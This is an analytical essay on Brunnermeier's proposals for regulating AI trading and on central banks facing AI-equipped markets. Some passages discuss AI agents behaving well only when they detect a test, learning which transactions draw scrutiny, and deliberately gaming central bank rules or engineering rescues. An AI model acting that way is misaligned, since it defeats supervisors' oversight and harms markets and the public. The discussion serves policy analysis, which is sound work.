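Brunnermeier warns that a switch that abruptly shuts down AI trading could make a crisis worse. Suppose a bank's program has just bought $100 million of shares and is about to sell futures of the same value to offset any loss. If the switch cuts it off between the two trades and shares fall by 5 percent, the bank loses $5 million. Lenders may then demand more collateral from the bank and others in the same position, just when the algorithms that normally supply most of the market's liquidity are off. Brunnermeier calls the switch an illusion because nobody will dare to use it if society cannot manage without AI trading. A working human trading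 venue would make the threat to use the switch more credible, because regulators could let essential trades move there.

His objection applies most strongly to a switch that turns everything off at once. A regulator could instead stop a single firm's program, or let all programs close existing positions but not open new ones. In the example, the bank could then still sell its futures. This would help less if many firms shared the faulty model, because most of them would need to close their positions at the same time.

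Someone would also have to press the switch in time. World Commerce Review's *How authorities should tackle AI challenges* notes that prices and liquidity may have shifted significantly before supervisors notice anything abnormal. An automatic switch would be faster, but traders could learn what triggers it, as they can with a circuit breaker.

### Human authorisation

Brunnermeier also suggests requiring a person to approve an AI agent's actions above a certain size. He wants somebody to be accountable if an AI system behaves like Nick Leeson, whose concealed trades brought down Barings Bank in 1995.

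The threshold for human approval is hard to set. Suppose a program places 10,000 orders a day, of which five exceed $10 million and 1,000 exceed $100,000. With a $10 million threshold, an officer can study each of the five properly, but the program can do a lot of damage with the other 9,995. With a $100,000 threshold, she has about 29 seconds per order in an eight-hour day and will probably approve almost all of them. The program might also learn to split a $12 million order in two, so the rule would have to count related orders together.

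Even with plenty of time, the person authorising a trade may not understand why the program proposed it. Brunnermeier concludes that authorisation would restore liability without restoring control. This goes a little too far, because she can often judge what a trade would do without knowing the reason for it. For example, she can refuse a trade that would double the firm's losses from a rise in interest rates. She has much less control over a long series of small trades that each look harmless. Making her personally liable for those would be unfair, and it would be better to hold the firm liable, since it chose the program and set her workload.

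### Approval before release

Brunnermeier considers having a regulator test AI products before they can be sold to the public, as happens with drugs. Finance already has similar checks, such as the review of a prospectus before a share offering. He sees why regulators would want to extend them to AI, because if neither the buyer nor the regulator can evaluate an AI adviser after it is sold, their last chance to stop a bad one may be before its release.

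Brunnermeier thinks the medical model works because a drug has three properties that AI products lack. A drug is stable, so trial results remain valid, whereas a developer may update an AI adviser every month. It is non-strategic, whereas an AI agent may behave well only because it detects a test. And it is bounded, so a limited set of trials can cover its effects, whereas an AI agent can do more things as it becomes more capable.

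Some ordinary financial products are also hard to test because regulators can't check every case. One of Brunnermeier's examples is a leveraged fund, which multiplies an index's daily moves. If an index rises by 10 percent one day and falls by 10 percent the next, it ends 1 percent lower. A fund that doubles each daily move gains 20 percent and then loses 20 percent, so it ends 4 percent lower. The fund's return depends on the whole path of the index, and no regulator can test every path. But anyone can use the fund's published rule to calculate its return for a given path, which is not possible with an opaque AI adviser.

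Brunnermeier wants approval of AI products to be renewed with each generation and easy to revoke. Regulators would test a product before release by attacking it and monitor it afterwards, and firms would put up collateral to cover possible losses. He cites the withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx as a model. The withdrawal also shows that drug approval is less final than he suggests, since regulators and manufacturers sometimes have to correct it years later.

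Frequent renewal would be expensive and slow. If a review takes three months and a developer produces a new version every month, customers will always be using a version at least three months old, even when a newer one fixes a dangerous fault. If the regulator exempts minor updates, it has to decide which are minor, which is difficult because a small change to a model can alter its behaviour in ways that are hard to foresee.

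### Supervisory capability parity

Brunnermeier's most ambitious rule is **supervisory capability parity**, which would bar anyone from releasing an AI model or AI-based financial product to the public unless the supervisor already has a more capable model. His slides call a version of this the "one generation ahead rule". He argues that otherwise the side that understands least would handle approval, monitoring and enforcement.

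His argument doesn't quite support the rule. He says a supervisor needs a model "at least as capable" as the one under review, but then requires a better one. A better model could save more human checking, as the proof by Dorner and colleagues suggests. But a supervisor with good access to a model can also find its faults using a weaker one, as the researchers who beat KataGo did.

A more capable model may also be no easier to understand. If it rates an AI adviser as safe, the supervisor has to decide whether to trust that rating, and she may be no better able to judge her own model than to judge the adviser. Testing the model on products with known flaws would help only partly, and so would a panel of AI checkers.

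Governments wouldn't necessarily have to build the best models themselves. A developer could give the supervisor its next model before releasing the current one. If it finished one model in January and a better one in September, the rule would require it to hold back the January model for eight months, unless the supervisor had obtained something better elsewhere. Foreign competitors not bound by the rule could sell their models in the meantime. The supervisor would also depend on a company for her main tool while judging that company's products.

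The rule also has a gap, because it covers only models and products released to the public, and a hedge fund has no reason to release its trading system. A fund could build a powerful system and trade with it against everyone else without ever needing approval. Since Brunnermeier's market scenario depends largely on such traders, he would have to extend the rule to systems that firms deploy privately.

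Policy in 2026 falls well short of parity. In June, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). This would give officials the same model as the public a few weeks early, whereas Brunnermeier wants them to have a better one. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Officials can therefore revoke access without a more capable model of their own, though they may need one to judge when they should.

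### Using the tools that exist

Rajan asked his audience to judge these proposals with finance's existing protections in mind, including capital, margins, supervision, and limits on size and borrowing.

A borrowing limit, for example, doesn't require a regulator to define AI. A fund with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of borrowed money loses all its own money if its assets fall by 10 percent. If a rule limits it to $30 million of assets, the same fall costs it $3 million and its lenders lose nothing. The limit works the same way whether a person or a program chose the assets. It also restricts careful funds as much as reckless ones, but so would most of Brunnermeier's proposals.

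The existing tools also have weaknesses. Lenders tend to demand larger margins when prices fall, which can force more sales, as Brunnermeier and Pedersen described. Limits on size don't stop a hundred small firms from selling on the same signal. Capital can absorb a loss, but it doesn't help anyone work out what a price means. Still, a regulator worried about AI traders could tighten borrowing limits now, but would have to design a human venue or a parity rule from scratch.

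Rajan concluded that "policy changes require more experience and debate". Brunnermeier may be close to this view, since his slides put a question mark after segmentation and circuit breakers. The case for waiting is weakest for the human venue, because experienced dealers may leave the business before anyone needs them. A trial would provide some of the experience that Rajan wants. Eurex introduced its delay as a temporary experiment on French and German share options, and by 2022 had extended it to all its share and index options. A regulator could open a slow venue for a few shares, close the fast venue for an hour on an announced day, and see who still quotes a price.

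## The central bank's contest with AI-equipped markets

Regulators can shield people from an AI-driven market, but a central bank needs that market to do its job. It directly controls only an overnight interest rate, at which hardly any households or firms borrow. Brunnermeier thinks AI could turn this dependence on traders into a weakness.

### From the policy rate to spending

Suppose, for illustration, that the central bank's rate is 3 percent and inflation is too high. Policy then works in four steps:

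1. The central bank announces a rule. It will raise its rate to 4 percent in a year's time if inflation is still above target.
2. Traders combine the rule with their own information. Some have noticed that factory orders are falling, so they think inflation may ease, and they put the chance of the rise at 60 percent.
3. Their trades set longer-term rates. A two-year bond yields roughly the average short-term rate that traders expect, plus a risk premium, which is the extra return they demand for bearing risk. Leaving the premium aside, the yield would be 3.5 percent if the rise were certain. At 60 percent it is 3.3 percent.
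4. Mortgage and business loan rates follow bond yields upwards, so people borrow and spend less, although the central bank has not yet changed its own rate.

Brunnermeier says that the central bank "recruits" the market. He borrows a comparison from Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, to Diego Maradona's run through the England defence in 1986. Maradona could run almost straight because the defenders moved to block the swerves they expected. Similarly, a central bank can keep its rate steady while traders' expectations of rate changes influence the economy.

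The central bank also learns from traders. It knows more about the economy as a whole, but each trader knows something about particular firms and customers, and bond yields reflect their combined knowledge. To use that knowledge, the central bank needs a good idea of the market's reaction function, just as traders need to understand the central bank's.

### The hall of mirrors

Suppose the two-year yield falls from 3.5 to 3.3 percent. Traders may have seen weak orders, or they may have misread a phrase in the governor's speech. If the central bank assumes the economy is weakening and softens its plans, the yield will fall again. The central bank may take this as confirmation, even though traders were reacting to its new plans, which were a reaction to the first fall in the yield.

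Morris and Shin (2005), in *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices*, trace the problem to a conflict between managing expectations and learning from them. The more a central bank persuades traders to adopt its forecast, the more prices reflect that forecast and the less the bank can learn from them. A central bank could ignore this conflict only if it already knew everything.

One example comes from October 1979, when the Federal Reserve began to emphasise growth in the money supply. It had published weekly money figures for some time, but traders now had a new reason to care about them. Over the next three years, the variance of the change in the three-month Treasury bill yield around each announcement was more than 30 times what it had been in the previous two years. Traders were reacting to what the Fed was watching and to how they expected other traders to react.

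In an interview at the 2026 symposium, Rajan raised the related concern that attempts to push down long-term yields can distort important market signals, according to the Hoover Institution's *Can Central Banks Rescue Us From High Interest Rates And Rising Debt?*

### Moving in small steps

Central banks also tend to change rates gradually. Estimates for the United States suggest that the Fed closes only about 15 percent of the gap between its current rate and its target each quarter, so it takes about a year to get halfway. Stein and Sunderam (2018), in *The Fed, the Bond Market, and Gradualism in Monetary Policy*, attribute part of this to a fear of upsetting bond traders. In their model, the Fed tries to minimise

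(i* − i)² + θ(Δi∞)²

Here i* is the rate the Fed thinks is right, which traders don't know, and i is the rate it sets. Δi∞ is the change in the rate that traders expect in the distant future, and θ measures how much the Fed dislikes such changes.

If i* rises by 100 basis points, the Fed may be tempted to raise its rate by only 25 so that traders underestimate the increase in i*. But traders who know this habit will treat the 25 points as the first of several steps, and long-term rates will rise by the full 100 anyway.

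A simplified version without random noise illustrates how the Fed and traders can get stuck. Suppose θ is 0.1875. If traders multiply every move by four, the Fed's loss from a move of x is (100 − x)² + 0.1875(4x)², and its best choice is 25. If they multiply every move by four-thirds, its best choice is 75. In both cases traders are right and long-term rates rise by 100, but in the first case the Fed's own rate is much further from where it should be. Stein and Sunderam conclude that society would be better off with central bankers who cared less about the bond market.

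They find signs of this concern in the Fed's transcripts. In March 1994, Chairman Alan Greenspan told colleagues that rates would eventually have to reach 4 to 4.5 percent, but he preferred a quarter-point move because half a point would create more instability. Between 1985 and 2011, terms such as "bond market" and "volatility" became about four times as common in the transcripts.

AI might reduce this problem. The Fed moves slowly in the model because it knows something about its target that traders don't. If AI let traders work out the target beforehand, small steps would no longer hide it, and the Fed would lose this reason for moving slowly. In Caballero and Simsek's *Monetary Policy with Opinionated Markets* (2022), traders sometimes misinterpret the Fed's view and overreact to an announcement, and uncertainty about these "tantrum shocks" makes the Fed move even more gradually. Software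 that helped traders read the Fed correctly would presumably make such shocks less common.

### When traders bet against the central bank

Brunnermeier accepts that the interests of the central bank and market participants mostly align in ordinary times. They can diverge sharply when the central bank commits its own balance sheet to defending a price.

The classic case is an attack on a currency peg. In 1992 Britain had promised to keep the pound above a minimum value against the German mark, and traders including George Soros borrowed pounds and sold them. Suppose a trader loses 1 percent in interest if the peg holds and gains 15 percent if it breaks. The bet is profitable on average if the chance of a break is above about 6 percent, and the selling raises that chance. Britain abandoned the peg that September. Traders can make the same kind of bet against a cap on bond yields, by selling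 bonds to the central bank at the price it has promised to defend and profiting if it stops buying.

Financial dominance is a less visible contest, in which investors' borrowing changes the central bank's best choice of interest rate. Suppose a fund with $5 billion of its own money holds $100 billion of ten-year bonds. If yields rise by one percentage point, the bonds lose about $8 billion and the fund fails. If many funds are in this position, the central bank may not dare to raise rates even when inflation is high. If each held only $20 billion of bonds, it would lose about $1.6 billion and survive, and the central bank could raise rates. Brunnermeier argues that large or colluding traders could create this situation deliberately by borrowing heavily.

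Brunnermeier adds that a predictable central bank makes the problem worse. When rates bring few surprises, measured risk falls, and lenders and risk managers allow funds to borrow more. Clear communication can therefore encourage the fragility that later prevents the central bank from doing what it said it would.

Emergency lending creates a similar temptation. A central bank is supposed to lend to solvent banks that are short of cash, not to insolvent ones, but in a run it may have only hours to tell them apart. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a single day after the bank had lost money on long-term bonds. The US authorities then protected all its deposits, including those above the insurance limit. People who expect such help have a reason to take more risk, since they keep the gains and the public bears part of the losses. Stein and Sunderam cite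 work by Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole on the underlying difficulty, that a central bank will want to ease policy once the financial sector is in distress, whatever it said beforehand.

All of this can happen without AI. Funds need only a rough idea of how the central bank will respond. The central bank may see the danger clearly and still be unable to avoid it.

### What asymmetric understanding adds

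Brunnermeier writes that AI would make the contest "lopsided" because traders' programs can learn from the central bank's public record while their own rules stay hidden. He says that models analyze the Fed chair's facial expressions, though he cites no evidence that this improves forecasts. He also expects AI to learn which transactions attract scrutiny and which variables the authorities' models leave out.

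This would make the hall of mirrors harder to escape. To separate its own reflection from real news, the central bank needs to know how much weight traders give to its words. A simple version, again an illustration, is

yield change = w × the central bank's hint + (1 − w) × traders' own news

Suppose the central bank hints at a rise of one point and yields go up by 0.8. If w, the weight traders put on the hint, is 0.6, their own news pointed to a rise of half a point. If w is 0.9, it pointed to a fall of one point. A central bank that doesn't know w therefore can't tell whether the economy is strong or weakening badly.

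The New York Fed surveys the large dealers in government bonds before every rate-setting meeting, asking what outcomes they expect and how likely they think each one is. The answers would become less useful if programs chose the trades and the people filling in the survey couldn't say why.

### Engineering a rescue

Brunnermeier's boldest claim is that AI-equipped traders would cause rescues as well as anticipate them. The central bank would understand the traders' decisive move only later, when it had no choice but to provide money, much as observers understood AlphaGo's Move 37 only later in the game.

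He doesn't describe such a move in detail. In a hypothetical case, AI programs at forty funds borrow overnight to buy government bonds. Each fund is too small to attract attention. The programs also buy contracts that will pay off if bond prices plunge and then recover. One morning lenders ask for more collateral, all forty funds sell, and buyers disappear. The central bank buys bonds to keep the market working. Weeks later it discovers that the funds made more on the contracts than they lost on the bonds.

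Brunnermeier is inconsistent about whether the authorities could detect such a scheme. He says they could not detect the gaming of monetary policy even afterwards, but that in emergency lending they would recognise the trap, though only afterwards. The difference matters because a central bank that recognises a trap can change its lending terms before the next one.

The traders would also need to forecast an emergency decision accurately, the kind of decision on which the simulated Fed committee did worst. And they would need to hold positions that benefit from the rescue. The authorities protected Silicon Valley Bank's depositors but not its shareholders.

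A program could learn to rely on rescues without planning to cause one, though. If a firm trains it on prices since 2008, the program may learn that buying in a panic usually pays, partly because central banks stepped in. It would then take risks that make sense only if they step in again. A supervisor would find no plan to force a rescue, and the program's owners might not know that it relies on one. This seems more likely than a deliberate trap, although rescues are rare, so the program would have few examples to learn from.

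### Preparing for the worst

Because the central bank could not tell how AI traders would respond, Brunnermeier concludes that it would have to follow a max-min strategy, choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. For illustration, suppose it is deciding whether to raise rates, and scores the outcomes as follows:

| | Financial system is sound | Financial system is fragile |
|---|---|---|
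| **Raise rates** | +4 | −10 |
| **Hold rates** | 0 | −2 |

If the central bank puts the chance of fragility at 10 percent, raising is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 on average and holding is worth −0.2, so it should raise. If it has to assume the worst, it holds, because raising would yield −10 and holding −2.

This can benefit traders who would lose from higher rates. Brunnermeier writes that their threat, in effect "tighten and the system breaks", is credible only if the system really is brittle. But against a max-min central bank, traders only need to prevent the bank from ruling out that the system is brittle, which gives them a reason to keep their positions hard to read. A max-min central bank would also be easy to predict, since it would back down whenever it was in doubt.

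A central bank without a precise estimate of the chance of fragility is not necessarily in this position. In the example, raising is the better choice as long as that chance is below one in three, so a central bank that is confident the chance is lower than that can go ahead.

Robust control, the method that Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed for decisions with an unreliable model, works in a similar way. The decision maker starts with a benchmark model, adds a limited set M of plausible alternatives, and chooses

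the action a that maximises the lowest expected payoff(a, m) for any model m in M

The central bank's decision depends on how wide a range of alternative models it considers. Suppose the chance of fragility is 10 percent in the benchmark model and up to 25 percent in the alternatives. In the worst of these models, raising rates is worth 0.5 and holding is worth −0.5, so the central bank still raises. If the alternatives go up to 50 percent, raising is worth −3 and holding is worth −1, so the central bank holds.

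Brunnermeier recognises that applying this method directly requires specifying the range of possible AI behaviour. But the simpler max-min strategy also needs a list of what could happen. If the central bank adds the possibility that inflation is about to get out of control, in which case holding scores −12 and raising scores +2, the worst outcome of holding becomes worse than the worst outcome of raising. A central bank following the max-min strategy would then raise.

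Max-min reasoning is most appropriate against an opponent who gains whatever the central bank loses. Traders are rarely in that position, because most of them would also suffer in a financial collapse unless they could be sure of a rescue.

### Many traders on the other side

The central bank can use AI too, as Rajan pointed out, and it has information and legal powers that traders lack. Supervisors can demand to see a bank's positions and make it hold more capital. If they find that borrowing is low throughout the financial system, they can lower their estimate of the system's fragility without understanding the trading programs.

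New data can also show how part of the market behaves. In *Investor Composition of Money Market Funds and Its Implications for Flow Dynamics*, Li, Panetta and Watts (2026) used newly available information on who owns money market funds, which invest savers' cash in very short-term debt. They found that funds owned mainly by banks had more volatile flows and were more likely to have large withdrawals. A central bank can use a pattern like this even if it can't explain each investor's decision. It has less information about activity outside the regulated banks, and Brunnermeier notes that tighter rules push risk there.

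The traders also compete with one another. In the simulated market of Dou and colleagues, collusion weakened as the number of traders rose. A fund that sees its rivals building a fragile position can keep some cash and buy their assets cheaply when they fail. Currency attacks are also hard to coordinate, because an attack may succeed only if enough traders join. In Anand and colleagues' work on fund withdrawals, language-model investors made different choices from one another when the right choice depended on what the others would do. Anand and colleagues think their results also apply to currency attacks.

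Rivals can still cause a crisis together without acting as one opponent. Anand and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yang in which two Q-learning speculators learned to trigger a currency attack. They also cite a model by Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann in which AI's speed and reliance on common data make the change from calm to crisis more abrupt. A central bank has good reason to prepare for a sudden rush by many rivals, but the steps that discourage one may differ from those that defeat a single cunning opponent.

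### Cash that moves faster

AI could also cause financial dominance by making ordinary savers quicker to move their money. Bank deposits and money market funds together hold more than $20 trillion in the United States (Im, Li and Wang, 2025, *What Drives the Substitution Between Bank Deposits and Money Market Funds?*). In a study of nine countries, Nikolaou (2025) found that when interest rates rise, money market funds attract cash mainly because savers want a better return. But many savers leave their money where it is. For example, someone with $50,000 in an account paying 0.5 percent gives up $1,750 a year if a fund pays 4 percent. An AI assistant with permission to move the money could transfer it in minutes.

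In some ways this would help the central bank. After a rate rise, banks would soon have to pay savers more, and they would probably charge borrowers more too. At present, even professionals can be slow to respond. In *The Imperfect Intermediation of Money-Like Assets*, Stein and Wallen (2023) found that between March 2022 and January 2023, one-month Treasury bills returned 0.29 percentage points less than lending to the Fed through its reverse repo facility, although both are very safe. They calculated that the gap would have been 0.19 points smaller if money market funds had switched readily between the two.

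Banks finance long-term loans with deposits they expect to keep. If a rate rise set off large withdrawals, some banks might fail, and the central bank might have to stop raising rates, even though nobody had planned to force it to.

There is some evidence that AI investors act more readily on their views than human investors do. Ouyang and Sui found that language models in their simulated market traded strongly on the returns they expected. Stefano Giglio and colleagues found in 2021 that human investors' portfolios respond only weakly to their expectations. But the models didn't have to log in to a brokerage account or overcome any reluctance to do so, and a household's AI assistant might still need its owner's approval to trade.

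Real investors follow AI advice to some extent. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62 percent said they used AI tools for investment decisions. Baldinger's *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (2026) linked conversations with an AI assistant to trading records on an American wealth management platform. Investors who adopted the assistant raised their investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. The study covers what people buy, so it doesn't show whether they move cash faster. Hortaçsu and Yoo's *When Cash Wakes Up* (2026) examines that question for institutional money market funds.

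Savers who react faster need not be more prone to panic. In *Sophisticated and Unsophisticated Runs*, Cipriani and La Spada (2020) found that when investors fled certain money market funds in March 2020, institutions left early because of the funds' underlying condition, while ordinary investors followed the crowd. Good AI advice might make ordinary investors behave more like institutions, which would mean fewer groundless runs but faster runs on weak funds.

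Large depositors can already empty a bank within a day, as they showed at Silicon Valley Bank. AI assistants would probably make more difference to small savers, whose slowness to move their money gives banks much of their cheap funding. These savers have little reason to flee a failing bank because their deposits are insured, but their assistants might move their money out of a healthy one for an extra half a percent of interest.

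## Proposed changes to central bank policy

In Brunnermeier's scenario, pressure from either traders or savers' AI assistants leaves a central bank with less control over the economy than it has today. He proposes four ways to regain some of it: simpler rules, a different way of communicating, less reliance on financial markets, and influence over the design of AI systems. In his slides, he calls these shifts counterintuitive, since they mostly reverse decades of central bank practice.

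### Simple, strict rules

A rule makes a central bank's promises easier to believe, because everyone can see when the bank breaks one, but discretion lets it respond to events nobody foresaw. Brunnermeier thinks central banks have spent this century writing ever more complex rules for the sake of efficiency. He considers this a losing strategy against traders who understand the system better, because every detail gives them something more to exploit.

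Suppose a central bank sets its rate by a formula with 40 inputs, including the gap between the yields of two rarely traded bonds. A trader who can widen that gap with $20 million of orders might lower the central bank's rate slightly and profit on a much larger position elsewhere. If the formula used only inflation and unemployment, she couldn't move any of its inputs by trading.

Bank regulators face the same choice between detailed and blunt rules. A detailed rule might require $8 of capital for every $100 of ordinary loans but only $1.60 for every $100 of assets in a "safe" class. A bank's AI system could then search thousands of assets for the riskiest ones in that class. A blunt rule of $5 for every $100 of any asset would end the search, but it would also triple the capital a bank needs for assets that really are safe and give the bank a reason to swap them for riskier ones that earn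 more. Brunnermeier accepts that blunt rules penalise good and bad risks alike. He calls the move to such rules "a retreat" and thinks central banks should say so.

Brunnermeier rejects two alternatives to simple rules. A central bank could have its own AI write a complicated rule, but the public wouldn't be able to follow it. Or it could go back to deciding case by case, but AI traders would find any pattern in its decisions, while everyone else would see only arbitrary choices. He wants the rules to be strict as well as simple, since exceptions would bring back discretion.

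Strict rules are hard to keep in an emergency. If a central bank has promised to lend only to banks, and a cyberattack stops a clearing house on which every bank depends, the central bank will probably lend to the clearing house anyway. Traders who expect this know that the rule isn't strict. Traders can also game simple rules. China's 2016 circuit breaker was simple, yet it seems to have set off a rush to sell. A simple rule is safest when it depends on things that traders can't easily influence, such as the inflation rate.

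### Carroll's linear contracts

The theoretical support for blunt rules comes from Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015), which considers an employer who knows only some of the things her worker could do. She can't see what he does, so she pays him according to what he produces. She judges each contract by the lowest average profit it might bring her. Carroll proved that, by this measure, some contract that pays the worker a fixed share of output does at least as well as any other.

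For illustration, suppose a trader can earn $900 for his firm's owner, and values the effort this takes at $100. With a one-third share he receives $300, so he is $200 better off. He may know other strategies, but he will switch only to one that leaves him at least as well off, so it must pay him at least $200 on average. The owner gets two dollars for every dollar he gets, so she can count on an average of at least $400. If his share is s, her guarantee is

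((1 − s) / s) × (900s − 100)

This gives $350 for a half share, $375 for a quarter and $400 for a third, which is the best she can do.

Suppose she instead offers a $300 bonus for earning at least $500. If the trader knows an effortless way to earn exactly $500, he will use it, collect the bonus and leave her with $200. Under the one-third share, he would get only $167 from the same trick, so he would rather do the work.

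The theorem assumes that both people care only about how much money they make on average, that the owner can't fine the trader, and that his unknown options could be almost anything. Carroll warns that the model doesn't suit situations where the agent might gain a lot from harmful actions, such as stealing everything he produces. A fund that profits from forcing a rescue may be in that position. The owner's guarantee also depends on knowing that the trader wants money. If the trader were an AI system that pursued something else, she couldn't be sure it would turn down a strategy that paid it less, so she would lose the guarantee.

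Even where the assumptions hold, the fixed share works because the trader does well only when the owner does. A flat capital requirement is just as simple but creates no such link. Carroll's best contract can also become more complicated, because it should take into account anything else the owner can observe that indicates how costly a strategy was. His theorem is therefore a better argument for making fund managers keep their own money at stake, which Rajan lists among today's safeguards, than for simplicity.

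### Fewer secrets, less predictability

Brunnermeier seems to contradict himself about communication. In the abstract he calls for "less strategic ambiguity", but later he writes that "there is a case for more opacity". Saphir quoted the second remark and wrote that central bankers might have to "speak in opaque terms".

A central bank can be open about its rule and still be unpredictable in a particular case, as tax inspectors are when they announce that they will audit one return in twenty, chosen at random. Brunnermeier wants some unpredictability because traders borrow more when they can predict what the central bank will do. But he argues that secrecy won't provide it, since AI can work out rules that nobody has announced. His slides put the words "no hidden rules" next to the end of constructive ambiguity. The only ambiguity he considers robust is genuine randomisation "within announced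 bounds".

**Constructive ambiguity** is deliberate vagueness about whether an authority will step in, meant to deter people from taking risks at its expense. A hypothetical firm shows how AI could end it. The firm is considering a gamble that will eventually leave it in trouble. It gains 10 if the central bank then rescues it and loses 10 if not, so the gamble pays only if the chance of rescue is above 50 percent. The central bank has said nothing definite. The firm's human managers guess that the chance is 40 percent, which makes the gamble worth

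0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2

They stay away. But an AI system that has studied every past crisis infers the true chance, 80 percent, and values the same gamble at

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = +6

A firm with that system gambles. The vagueness now deters only the people who can't see through it.

If the central bank announced that it would rescue such firms with a probability of exactly 40 percent, and used a truly random draw, both firms would calculate −2 and stay away. AI would have no hidden pattern to find. But once a firm is about to fail, it is too late for the threat of no rescue to deter it. If the failure would cost the economy $50 billion and a rescue would cost $10 billion, a central bank that has drawn "no rescue" will be tempted to ignore the draw. An AI system that has learned this will again estimate the chance of rescue at near 80 percent. The central bank must therefore be bound to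 the draw by a law, or some other commitment, that it can't easily escape in a crisis.

The firm in this example stays away because the 40 percent chance of a rescue is below the 50 percent it needs, not because the rescue is random. A certain refusal would deter it even more, so the reason to use a lottery is to keep some rescues possible. Firms can also use published odds to work out which gambles are still profitable. At 40 percent, a gamble that gains 20 with a rescue and loses 10 without one has an expected value of +2, so firms would look for gambles like it.

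A central bank might announce that it will buy between $10 billion and $30 billion of bonds in a market panic and choose the amount at random. A trader who cares only about average profit will treat this much like a promise to buy $20 billion. Only traders who couldn't absorb the losses if the bank bought little, for example because they have borrowed heavily, will be more careful.

A crisis involving many firms is even harder. If forty firms have made the same gamble and the central bank draws separately for each, about 24 of them will fail. If it draws once for all of them, there is a 60 percent chance that all forty will fail. Either result might be bad enough for the central bank to override the lottery.

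Contract theory gives randomisation some support. Carroll's theorem compares only contracts without a lottery. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that, in Carroll's setting, the employer can strictly improve her guarantee by choosing at random among several fixed shares whenever her best single contract pays the worker a positive share. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gain can be arbitrarily large and that she doesn't have to commit to the lottery beforehand.

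This last finding doesn't solve the central bank's problem. The employer has no reason to cheat because, in the worst case she is guarding against, every share in the lottery is equally good for her. A central bank watching a large firm collapse isn't indifferent between rescuing it and letting it fail. The worker in the model also learns his share before he decides what to do, whereas the firm has to gamble before it learns whether it will be rescued.

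### Explaining decisions to people and machines

A central bank that chooses which firms to rescue at random will struggle to justify the result. If two similar firms get into trouble in the same month and the draw saves only one, the governor can explain to parliament why the chance of rescue was 40 percent, but she can't explain to the other firm's employees why theirs wasn't saved. The draw does at least rule out favouritism, which vague promises cannot do.

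Unpredictability also raises long-term interest rates, because investors demand more compensation for risk when they are less certain what the central bank will do. Central banks became more open partly to reduce this uncertainty, and Brunnermeier acknowledges the benefit. Adding a random element to ordinary interest-rate decisions would lose some of it. The case for randomness is weaker for these decisions, where the interests of traders and the central bank mostly align, than for rescues, where traders have more to gain from knowing what the central bank will do.

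Brunnermeier suggests that central banks hold two press conferences, because the same words can affect people and machines differently. If a governor promises to do whatever is necessary to keep the bond market open, savers may feel reassured and leave their money where it is, but a trading program may treat the promise as a limit on its losses and buy more bonds with borrowed money. One press conference would give people a reassuring account, and the other would be for machines, "in the form of training data". He also mentions treating AI agents as influencers, presumably because they shape what their users believe.

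Brunnermeier expects these remedies to help only partly. Machines can also read the press conference meant for people. If it and the machine version contain different information, traders with good AI will combine them, and everyone else will be further behind. If they contain the same information, the machine version mainly changes the format. A precise statement of the policy rule that any cheap program can read might still be useful, because it would help smaller investors catch up. But it would not stop a program from exploiting the promise about the bond market.

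Kevin Warsh's franker style at the Federal Reserve can fit this advice. A chairman who says openly how he will respond to inflation leaves fewer hidden rules for AI to find. Warsh would depart from Brunnermeier's advice only if he were equally open about which firms or markets the Fed would rescue, because traders could then count on those rescues.

The Fed has shown little sign of preparing for such a choice. Judge (2026) points out in *The AI Threat to Financial Stability* that when Warsh announced a task force on AI and other new technologies, he mentioned the Fed's employment and inflation goals but not financial stability. In April, Warsh's predecessor Jerome Powell and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a meeting on one part of the problem, what advanced AI models could mean for cybersecurity in banks.

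### Acting around the market

Brunnermeier's third proposed shift is for the central bank to influence the economy directly instead of through traders' expectations. If it wants a two-year bond yield of 3.5 percent and traders have set it at 3.3 percent, it can sell two-year bonds until the yield rises. It can also direct credit, for example by lending at low rates to banks that agree to lend the money to small firms. Or it can offer the public a central bank digital currency, an electronic form of cash, and pay interest on it. A one-point rise in that interest rate would bring someone holding $10,000 in the currency an extra $100 a year, regardless of what bond traders expected.

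Each method has drawbacks. A central bank that fixes a bond yield can no longer learn from it. Brunnermeier replies that the central bank would learn less from prices anyway in his scenario, but a poor signal can still be better than none. Directed credit requires officials to choose which borrowers deserve help, and the borrowers will lobby them. A digital currency that pays interest would compete with bank deposits, and AI assistants could move savings into it within minutes. Limiting how much each person may hold would protect the banks but weaken the effect of the currency's interest rate.

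Brunnermeier compares the result to central banking in emerging and developing economies. Where few investors trade bonds, a central bank can't rely on them to pass on its decisions, so it uses blunter tools, such as setting how much cash banks must hold in reserve, capping their lending, or buying and selling foreign currency. It accepts that its policy will affect the economy less precisely and keeps a larger balance sheet as a buffer. These countries show that a central bank can work this way, but their experience may not carry over to an economy with large financial markets, where a firm denied a bank loan because of a lending cap can often borrow from a fund instead.

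The direct methods could be useful even if the central bank rarely used them. In the earlier example, a central bank preparing for the worst scored raising rates at −10 and holding them at −2 if the financial system was fragile, so it held them. Suppose it could lend directly to businesses if the funds that normally finance them failed, and this reduced the damage from −10 to −1. Raising rates would then have a better worst outcome than holding them, so traders could no longer stop the central bank by threatening a collapse. Brunnermeier calls such alternatives "threat points". The threat works only if the central bank has the staff, the legal powers and some practice in making the loans.

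A lending scheme that exists mostly on standby would also soften the conflict with Warsh and others who want central banks to own less, because it doesn't require a large balance sheet in normal times. Trading along the yield curve is harder to reconcile with their aims, because a central bank must own bonds before it can sell them to push a yield up. Brunnermeier warns that such trading may also invite the kind of attack that traders make on a currency peg.

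### Vetting traders' models

The last shift is for those who want to avoid blunt rules "at any price". Central banks would work with AI companies to shape the general-purpose models on which financial firms build their systems, and supervisors would vet those systems. Brunnermeier's template is the internal ratings-based approach, introduced in 2004 as part of the international banking rules known as Basel II. Once a supervisor has approved a bank's own model, the bank can use it instead of standard risk weights to calculate how much capital it needs against bad loans.

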